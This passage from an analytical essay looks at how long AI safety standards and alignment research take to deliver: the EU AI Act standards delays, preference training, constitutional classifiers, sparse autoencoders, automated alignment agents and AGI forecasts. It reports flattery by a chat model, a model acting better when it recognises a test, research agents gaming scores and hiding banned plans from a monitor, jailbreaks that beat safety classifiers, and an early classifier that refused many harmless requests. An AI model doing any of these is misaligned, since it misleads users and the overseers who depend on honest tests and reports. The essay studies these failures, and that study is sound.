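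However, the committee could not simply have begun when the request arrived. Parliament had not yet agreed its position on the Act, and negotiators settled the text only that December. The Commission had followed the recommendation from the critical path to request standards before the law was finished, but the experts had no final text to work from, and the Commission later had to amend its request.

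The standards writers also had little existing work to copy. ISO already had standards on managing risk, but they mostly concern risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. According to DIN's summary, the draft risk management standard specifically excludes risks to organisations. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, is a useful comparison because its standards could build on decades of earlier work. The Commission requested those standards in February 2025, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026, 21 months later.

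The number of people involved probably slowed the work too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that their AI committee had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Most experts on such committees are volunteers or have employers who pay for their time, and each objection needs an answer.

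### The emergency measures

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already working on them. They also let a standard with a positive Enquiry skip the Formal Vote, with any comments from the Enquiry left for the next version. Deferring the comments probably saves more time than skipping the eight-week vote, because the committee doesn't have to revise the text before publication. But companies may then have to follow a standard with known defects.

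Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. People were already disputing who writes these standards. Questions to the Commission about the committee's transparency and range of experts were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness may be right, but it will probably not speed up the remaining drafts.

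### How the omnibus dealt with the delay

The Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards were late. The duties could legally have begun on time, since standards are voluntary, but each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act required. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers judged that the extra cost was not justified.

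The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council made those dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but they have no guarantee that all the standards will be ready by then.

The cybersecurity standard has little margin for delay. If it comes out on 12 January 2027 and the Commission takes about three months to cite it, as it did with the quality management standard, companies will have between seven and eight months before the duties begin on 2 December 2027. But according to CEN-CENELEC's record, the draft went to Enquiry more than eight months late. Another eight-month delay would push the citation to mid-December, after the duties had begun.

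For AI in products such as medical devices, the omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws. These must build on the general AI standards the Commission has already cited, so a late general standard delays the specialised ones, whose users face the August 2028 deadline.

If a harmonised standard is late, the Commission can also bypass the standards bodies by adopting *common specifications*, its own technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. But under the AI Act (European Union, 2024), it should first consider whether the delay is due to technical complexity. This is sensible, because officials who took over an unfinished draft would still have to solve its technical problems. According to the omnibus, common specifications were also late.

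### Faster and slower routes

Standards for AI and computing can come from elsewhere. The table compares the time to publication, which can differ from the time until the document has any force.

| Document | Start | Publication | Months | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | First meeting, September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 | Signatories can rely on it, without a presumption of conformity |
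| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Order from Congress, January 2021 | January 2023 | 25 | Voluntary |
| AI Act quality management standard | Commission's request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 | Presumption of conformity once cited |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | About 2020 | December 2023 | Roughly 40 | Voluntary, but auditors can certify companies |
| NIST's first post-quantum cryptography standards | Call for proposals, December 2016 | August 2024 | 92 | Binding on US federal agencies |

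The code of practice was the fastest because it didn't require consensus. Nearly a thousand participants commented, but the independent experts who chaired the work decided what went into the text. They still missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. Signing was voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and don't give a presumption of conformity.

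The code also left out detail. One measure requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The measure needed clarification, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist. It came out in October 2026, more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Even so, producing a usable code in nine months was an achievement. None of the standards in the AI Act request covers general-purpose models, so without the code their developers would have had only the Act and official guidance.

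The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is not legally binding and has no specific requirements. It describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage AI risks, but doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 went through the full formal process, but it still mostly covers how a company organises its work. An auditor can certify that the company has a process for assessing risk, which doesn't show that its AI is safe. The SL5 Task Force finished its first draft in a year, but it is a non-profit group and didn't need a vote by national standards bodies.

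NIST's cryptography competition shows how extra years of testing can keep flawed methods out of a standard. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break most of today's public-key encryption, so NIST asked researchers worldwide to propose replacements and to attack each other's proposals. It received 82 proposals, accepted 69 as complete and narrowed them down over several rounds. In 2020 it named a method called Rainbow as a finalist. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop, and others broke SIKE, another surviving candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardised all its finalists in 2020, it would have finished four years sooner, but people would have been asked to install a method that was later broken.

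The lead time continued after publication because organisations still have to replace the old encryption. A draft NIST plan from 2024 would let them keep using some of it until 2035, nearly 19 years after the call for proposals.

### When no reliable test exists

Cryptographers could test each other's proposals by trying to break them, but for many dangerous AI capabilities, no conclusive test exists, and a faster standards-setting process can't produce one. A committee can standardise how to run a test, but that doesn't help if the result fails to predict the harm.

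Biological weapons are an example. Developers promise stronger protections once a model gives dangerous help to a weapon-builder, but they define that point differently and often check it with tests that outsiders can't see. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a common minimum threshold from the expected harm that a model adds. For each route to an attack, they use

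added harm = (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. They add up the results for all routes.

For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year and from tests in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Even there, they call their parameter values illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

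Suppose there are ten attempted biological attacks a year and each success kills 10,000 people. A model that raises the chance of success by two percentage points adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, while one that raises it by a tenth of a point adds 100. A virology quiz can show that a model knows the subject, but not which of these increases is closer to the truth. A standard with a limit of 500 expected deaths a year would therefore require auditors to make a judgement that the quiz can't support.

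The European drafts deal with this kind of uncertainty by leaving decisions to providers. According to DIN, the risk management draft requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable level. The cybersecurity draft acknowledges that techniques are not equally mature for all systems, and lets a provider use alternatives it can justify. An auditor can check whether a provider followed its own criteria, but may have little basis for rejecting weak criteria.

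The missing test can also determine how long a standard takes. Suppose a committee needs 36 months to write a standard and must have a validated test for the last 12. If researchers deliver the test by month 24, they cause no delay. If they deliver it in month 48, the standard comes out in month 60, and the committee could not publish before month 48 even if it finished its remaining work immediately. Money spent on the test would then save more time than any reform of voting rules.

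### Interim standards

Anterola and colleagues would rather have an imperfect common standard now. They argue that without common minimum thresholds, a company with weak rules puts pressure on its competitors to weaken theirs. Their proposed minimum would let auditors compare companies immediately, leave each company free to be stricter, and change as better evidence arrives. They think such a minimum can already be set for AI that automates AI research, where the threshold would depend on how fast AI progress speeds up rather than on a model of harm.

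The opposing worry is that a weak standard becomes permanent. Companies build their products and contracts around it, and those that meet it have little reason to support a stricter one. In the EU, they would be presumed to comply with the law, which would protect them while they resist a change to the standard. ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years. Mitch and colleagues warn that an industry-led scheme may start with weaker requirements to attract more companies.

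Password rules show how long bad advice can last. In the early 2000s NIST published guidance that led many organisations to require special characters and regular password changes. People responded by making predictable changes to their old passwords. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but many organisations kept the old rules for years, partly because auditors still expected them.

The case for an interim standard is strongest for requirements that don't need a pass mark, such as the records a developer must keep or the access it must give to outside testers. An interim pass mark is riskier and should at least have an expiry date. If the Commission cited such a standard for only two years, companies would then lose the presumption of conformity unless a committee had replaced the standard in time. Judging by how long the AI Act standards have taken, two years is too short for a committee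 that starts on the second version only after the first is published.

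## Bringing alignment research to the point of use

A standards committee that lacks a reliable test has to wait for researchers to find one, and many protections against dangerous AI depend on research in the same way. *Alignment research* looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It includes *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, and methods of testing models for bad behaviour. A method goes through four stages on its way to being useful:

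1. Idea: someone describes the method and gives reasons why it might work.
2. Laboratory result: an experiment shows that it works on some model.
3. Use in a deployed model: a developer applies it to a system that the public or a company's own staff depend on.
4. Evidence good enough to rely on: people have sound reasons to expect the method to hold when a failure would be catastrophic.

The lead time of an alignment method should end at the fourth stage, when the method becomes reliable. Most published dates are for the second and third stages, because there is no agreed point at which the fourth is complete. A law, by contrast, enters into force on a published date.

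Testing alone can't easily supply one. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 3,000, that chance is 5 percent, so passing all 3,000 tests is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But a model with that failure rate would still fail 10,000 times a day if it handled ten million conversations daily. This calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model can tell when someone is testing it. And the next, more capable model may behave differently, so developers have to gather some of the evidence again.

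OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a plan for controlling AI much smarter than people, says in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can schedule when it will be met, because that community has no procedure for deciding that it is convinced.

### Learning from human feedback

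In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on human judgements instead of a hand-written score. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give every clip a score *r*, such that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88 percent of the time. The system then practises whatever earns a high score. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

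OpenAI tried the method on language models in 2019 and on summarizing text in 2020. InstructGPT, a model trained this way to follow instructions, became the default for OpenAI's paying developers in January 2022, 55 months after the 2017 paper. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, after 65 months. Part of the delay was probably the wait for better models, because no language model in 2017 was good enough to be worth turning into an assistant.

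Training on preferences is now routine. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents chose how to make a small model less power-seeking, and 95 percent of the methods they proposed used some form of preference training. But this training teaches a model to do what people approve of, which isn't always what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users, and traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The method also needs people who can judge the answers. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such methods won't scale to AI much smarter than people, because people won't be able to supervise it. After more than nine years, learning from human feedback is firmly at the third stage, and if OpenAI is right, it can't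 reach the fourth by itself for the most capable systems.

### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it flags as dangerous. Websites used classifiers to filter abusive comments long before chatbots. It is harder to resist *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around a model's safety training.

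In January 2025 Anthropic published results for *constitutional classifiers*, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. Over two months, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that gets answers to every forbidden question on a list, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a revised version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, with few extra refusals, and needed about 24 percent more computing power. Anthropic put the revised version online as a public challenge that February, and someone found a universal jailbreak within the week.

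Anthropic deployed classifiers of this type in May 2025, less than four months after the paper, when it activated its ASL-3 protections. A filter can be deployed this quickly because it is separate from the main model, so a company can add or replace it without retraining that model. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that needed much less compute to run and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

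These systems make misuse slower and harder but haven't made it impossible. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every AI system it had tested, although some had taken its experts many times longer than others. Classifiers are probably closer to the fourth stage than the other two methods here, since a company can pay people to attack them and measure how long it takes to break them. They also address a narrower problem, because a filter for questions about biological weapons won't stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal through steps that look harmless.

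### Interpretability by sparse autoencoders

A language model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret, because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that re-describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of *features*. Researchers train it to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (total activity of the features)

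The first term keeps the description accurate. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once, which pushes each feature toward a single meaning that a person can recognise.

Several groups published results on small language models in autumn 2023. In October, Anthropic decomposed 512 neurons of a toy model into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 it extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and showed that turning a feature up or down changed the model's behaviour. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, the model brought almost every conversation round to the bridge.

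Progress toward practical use was less smooth. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, a much simpler technique, at detecting harmful intent in requests, and the team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic continued that work, and in September 2025 it used sparse autoencoder features in its pre-release safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The features showed that the model represented some tests as tests. When researchers suppressed those features, the model behaved somewhat worse, so its good results were partly a response to being tested.

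As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are one of several tools for auditing a model. They can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss, but a clean result doesn't rule out a problem, because the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant feature. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers also read the main model's internal activity, but they use linear probes instead of sparse autoencoders.

| Method | Laboratory result | First major use | Months between | Stage in late 2026 |
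|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 55 | Third, in routine use |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 | Third, under constant attack |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | September 2025, in an audit | 23 | Early third |

Three methods are too few for a reference class, and all three reached use, which others have not. In December 2021 researchers posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues still listed it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. It is therefore a censored case, which has taken at least 56 months and whose total time is not yet known.

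### Two deadlines

Two authors of the 2017 paper on human feedback, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, later put their names to public deadlines for alignment research.

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To ensure they could trust this researcher, they would use AI to help judge its work during training, search its behaviour and internals for problems, and test their checks on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

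OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, a little over ten months into its planned four years and just after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got anything close to 20 percent of the company's computing power and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had defined whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

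The team did produce one well-known result, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and other people took up that line of research. But the four-year forecast was of little use, because it depended on a budget that the company reviewed every quarter and, according to Kahn's sources, on one senior person who could win arguments about it. An outsider estimating how long a research programme will take should consider how likely it is to keep its staff and computers, as well as how hard the problem is.

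In April 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal of reliably detecting most AI model problems by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). That allowed 20 months if the deadline was the start of 2027, or 32 if it was the end. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei was less confident about the larger aim of a dependable scan that could diagnose even very advanced AI. He bet that interpretability would achieve this within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too quickly to allow that much time.

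On the later reading, the deadline is still a year away. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since the published audits find some problems but can't show what share of the total they found. Checking whether the words "most" and "reliably" are satisfied would also require a list of all the problems, and no such list exists. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, which he thought could allow another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. This suggests he didn't think the work was nearly finished.

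### Work that more people can't speed up

Both deadlines were based on the assumption that a concentrated effort could speed up research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research non-profit, argued in 2022 that this is true of only part of the work. He distinguished *parallel* work, which people can divide up and do at the same time, from *serial* work, in which each step has to wait for the one before.

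Soares illustrated this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

With 40 people, the job takes 25 years if four do the serial pieces and the other 36 each do five parallel pieces in a row. With 184 people, the parallel work is finished after five years, but the job still takes 25, as it would with 10,000 people. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a decision that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few to finish the job, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares was criticising researchers who speed up AI to get better models to study. In his view, they lose irreplaceable serial time in exchange for parallel work that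 more people could do later anyway.

He thought the close observation of existing models was mostly parallel work, since many researchers could do it at once. He considered theory mostly serial. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often forms around slightly wrong concepts, and finding better ones then takes a new generation that is trained in the field but young enough to rethink it.

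Soares offered the 25 years as an illustration and gave no evidence that alignment has any step that long. People who expect alignment to be more like engineering reply that countries at war have sped up technology a great deal by hiring more engineers. They also argue that practical know-how may be enough to align the next generation of models, which could then help align the one after. Soares would answer that engineers can work in parallel only once someone has worked out what to build, and that nobody has. The three histories above fit the engineering view better, but they all cover methods that work on today's models.

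In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord had looked at the same question more generally in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which asks when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. One reason to work later is that people cannot see the distant future clearly, so research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

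Four considerations favour working earlier:

- Changing course is worth more the sooner it happens.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer.
- Recruiting people produces more work later on. An early hour of it could perhaps yield a hundred.
- Some research has *serial depth*, a long sequence of stages like the floors of a skyscraper.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, the time needed for the longest chain of dependent steps. The examples he knew from business needed a couple of years at most, compared with Soares's 25. This is the main source of their disagreement. If the chain takes two years, a funder can wait for a clearer view of the problem and then hire heavily, but if it takes 25, the funder has probably already missed the latest start date.

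They would therefore give different advice about adding people late. In Soares's view, late recruits can finish the experiments but can't make up for theoretical work that should have begun a decade earlier. Ord would be happy for most of the specific research to be done late, provided that somebody had spent the early years recruiting and training people to do it. He also cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, the book known for its rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the existing staff have to stop and train them.

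When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait when far less time remains, because researchers can now study the systems they are worried about.

### Whether AI researchers remove the limit

An AI company can now add researchers by running more copies of a model. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why some work would still have to be done in sequence. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, treats useful research effort as the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools allow people or machines to divide up, coordinate and recombine. If a project can use at most a thousand agents at once, ten thousand won't finish it sooner.

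His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. It won't do that in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because someone has to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments have the same problem. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but within each run many calculations can't start until earlier ones finish.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers need no years of training, can share their notes instantly, and may become better than people at judging which experiments are worth running. Better judgment could shorten even the serial work, because researchers would spend less time on unproductive experiments. Trammell says that hardly anyone has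 studied how much research can be done in parallel. The limit on parallel work applies to AI capabilities research too, so AI may also take longer to reach the thresholds that alignment researchers are trying to beat.

### What AI has done so far

Experiments on automated alignment research became more common in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces failures such as flattery and political bias in language models with little human help. In April, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its agents outperformed human researchers on the question of how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, which the Superalignment team had studied earlier.

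The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is broader. It covers ten failures, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and power-seeking. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, and write it up before seeing any result. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, it calculated

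gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40 to 70 percent on a test would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by doing well on only one test.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so the improvement came from the methods themselves.

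For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

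The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also inflated by luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check on side effects was loose too. It rejected a method only if it clearly lowered the model's general ability, which at these sample sizes took a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

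A smaller test came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. If the result holds up, an agent did in days most of what the full process achieves, at least as measured by this audit. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score.

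These results cover only failures that people already know how to measure, because the agents work by improving a score and can't start until people have built the test. The agents also got feedback about every half hour. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only during days of independent work, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't check whether the improvements last when a model goes through extensive further training on other tasks. The study also doesn't cover research where people have to judge the answer and may get it wrong. An automated researcher's mistakes would be most dangerous there, because they could go unnoticed.

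Monitors confirmed that the agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents only reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but some tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

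The study suggests that where a good test exists, getting from an idea to a laboratory result can take hours instead of months. The total time then depends mainly on building the test and gathering evidence for the fourth stage, and both still require a lot of human work.

### A calculation with an unmeasured number

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how long safety research would need under one set of assumptions. He took most of his inputs from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. These inputs are the group's judgements, and Gan says clearly that they aren't estimates.

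His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes another 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control on the way. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, since a rival would otherwise catch up. AI must therefore reach that level within at most 30 months (18 + 12) of the scenario's start.

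The minimum time for the research follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge gained along the way, the final model would carry a *hazard* (a rate of risk) of 2.82 a month just from being in operation. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month. The hazard therefore has to fall by a factor of 2.82 / 0.0492, or about 57.
2. Halving something 5.8 times divides it by about 57, so researchers need 5.8 halvings.
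3. A laboratory that spends its usual 5 percent of computing power on safety removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month. If it spends everything on safety, it learns 2.74 times as fast, and one halving takes 2.9 months.
4. The minimum is therefore about 17.2 months, which fits into 30.

Even in this model, a late twentyfold increase in the share of computing power makes learning less than three times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

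The 8.3 percent figure determines the result, but nobody has measured it. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict outside assessment of risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If research is *a* times as productive as he assumed, the minimum becomes 17.2 / *a* months.

| Productivity (*a*) | Months per halving | Minimum months | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
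|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.9 | 17.2 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 4.3 | 24.9 | Yes, but only just |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 28.7 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 34.4 | No |
| 0.25 | 11.7 | 68.8 | No |

Below a productivity of about 0.57, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no plan can work. Just above that, the minimum is under 30 months, but a plan may still fail because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop the model. Gan found a plan that works at 0.69 or higher. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it, and safety research gets the rest. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

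Customers would get nothing for 30 months under that plan. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless, but a company with no customers might struggle to pay for it. At a productivity of 1, a milder plan has 7.5 months of pure safety research, followed by some service to customers.

The plan also needs early lessons to stay useful. If half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last one, the plan requires a productivity above 1. Soares would probably expect a loss like that, since he thinks a field may have to replace its basic concepts along the way.

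Many people also think the starting risk is much lower than 75 percent. Gan reports that his thresholds stay the same at 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent and the ceiling and productivity don't change, the hazard has to fall about 12-fold, and the minimum drops from 17.2 months to about 10.5.

The experiments on automated research do not show how much it would reduce the monthly risk of catastrophe. One closed 85 percent of a gap on deception tests, but nobody knows how to convert a small model's test scores into a fall in that risk. Finding out would be valuable. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only productivity below 0.69 has to accept a plan under which customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator could rule out anything below 1, a milder plan would be possible,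 and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

The calculation leaves out any extra research done before the 18 months begin. At the usual 5 percent share, one halving takes about eight months. If researchers completed two additional halvings beforehand, and what they learned carried over to the later models, the minimum at a productivity of 1 would fall from 17.2 months to about 11.3, and the two promises would be impossible to keep only if productivity were below about 0.38.

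## How uncertain the threshold dates are

Gan's 30 months begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. Forecasters disagree by years about when that will happen. Between December 2025 and August 2026, one of the best known moved his forecast about two years earlier. Latest start dates are calculated from threshold dates like this one, so they are at least as uncertain.

### How to read a forecast

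Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years instead of naming one. Toby Ord reproduces one such forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo's most likely year for such AI to arrive, the *mode*, is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will exist by then. His *median* is 2030, the year by which he thinks such AI is as likely as not to exist. His *80 percent interval* runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which leaves a one in ten chance of an earlier date and a one in ten chance of a later one. The distribution is lopsided because such AI could arrive decades after 2030 but at most a few years before it.

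Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later. A planner who enters "2030" in the formula prepares for the next term and ignores the other periods, whose combined probability is 65 percent.

Forecasting a single year also misleads the public. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "four years" understands three to five, and that people dismiss a forecaster once the named year passes without the predicted event. The AI 2027 scenario has this problem. One of its authors explains in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that its story ran faster than the authors' medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. A commenter there adds that a writer who keeps choosing the most likely next event will arrive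 at a date earlier than even the true mode. Adding up the usual duration of each stage underestimates the lead time for much the same reason.

Ord advises holding a broad distribution over dates, because anyone with a narrow one has to assume that many well-informed people are almost certainly wrong. His argument is weaker if some of those people have better evidence than others, and staff at AI companies do see models that outsiders don't. Either way, he seems right to warn ministers that uncertainty doesn't entitle them to pick whichever credible date suits them.

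### What each forecast dates

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Ord forecasts when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

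On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, "weakly general AI" means one system that passes a short set of tests, including a Turing test and an old Atari game. The site's harder question, about the first general AI system, also requires robotic skills such as assembling a model car.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one could delay the date. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, answered 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80 percent. This implies a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so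 the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
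| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | AI matching top experts | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | – |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | – |

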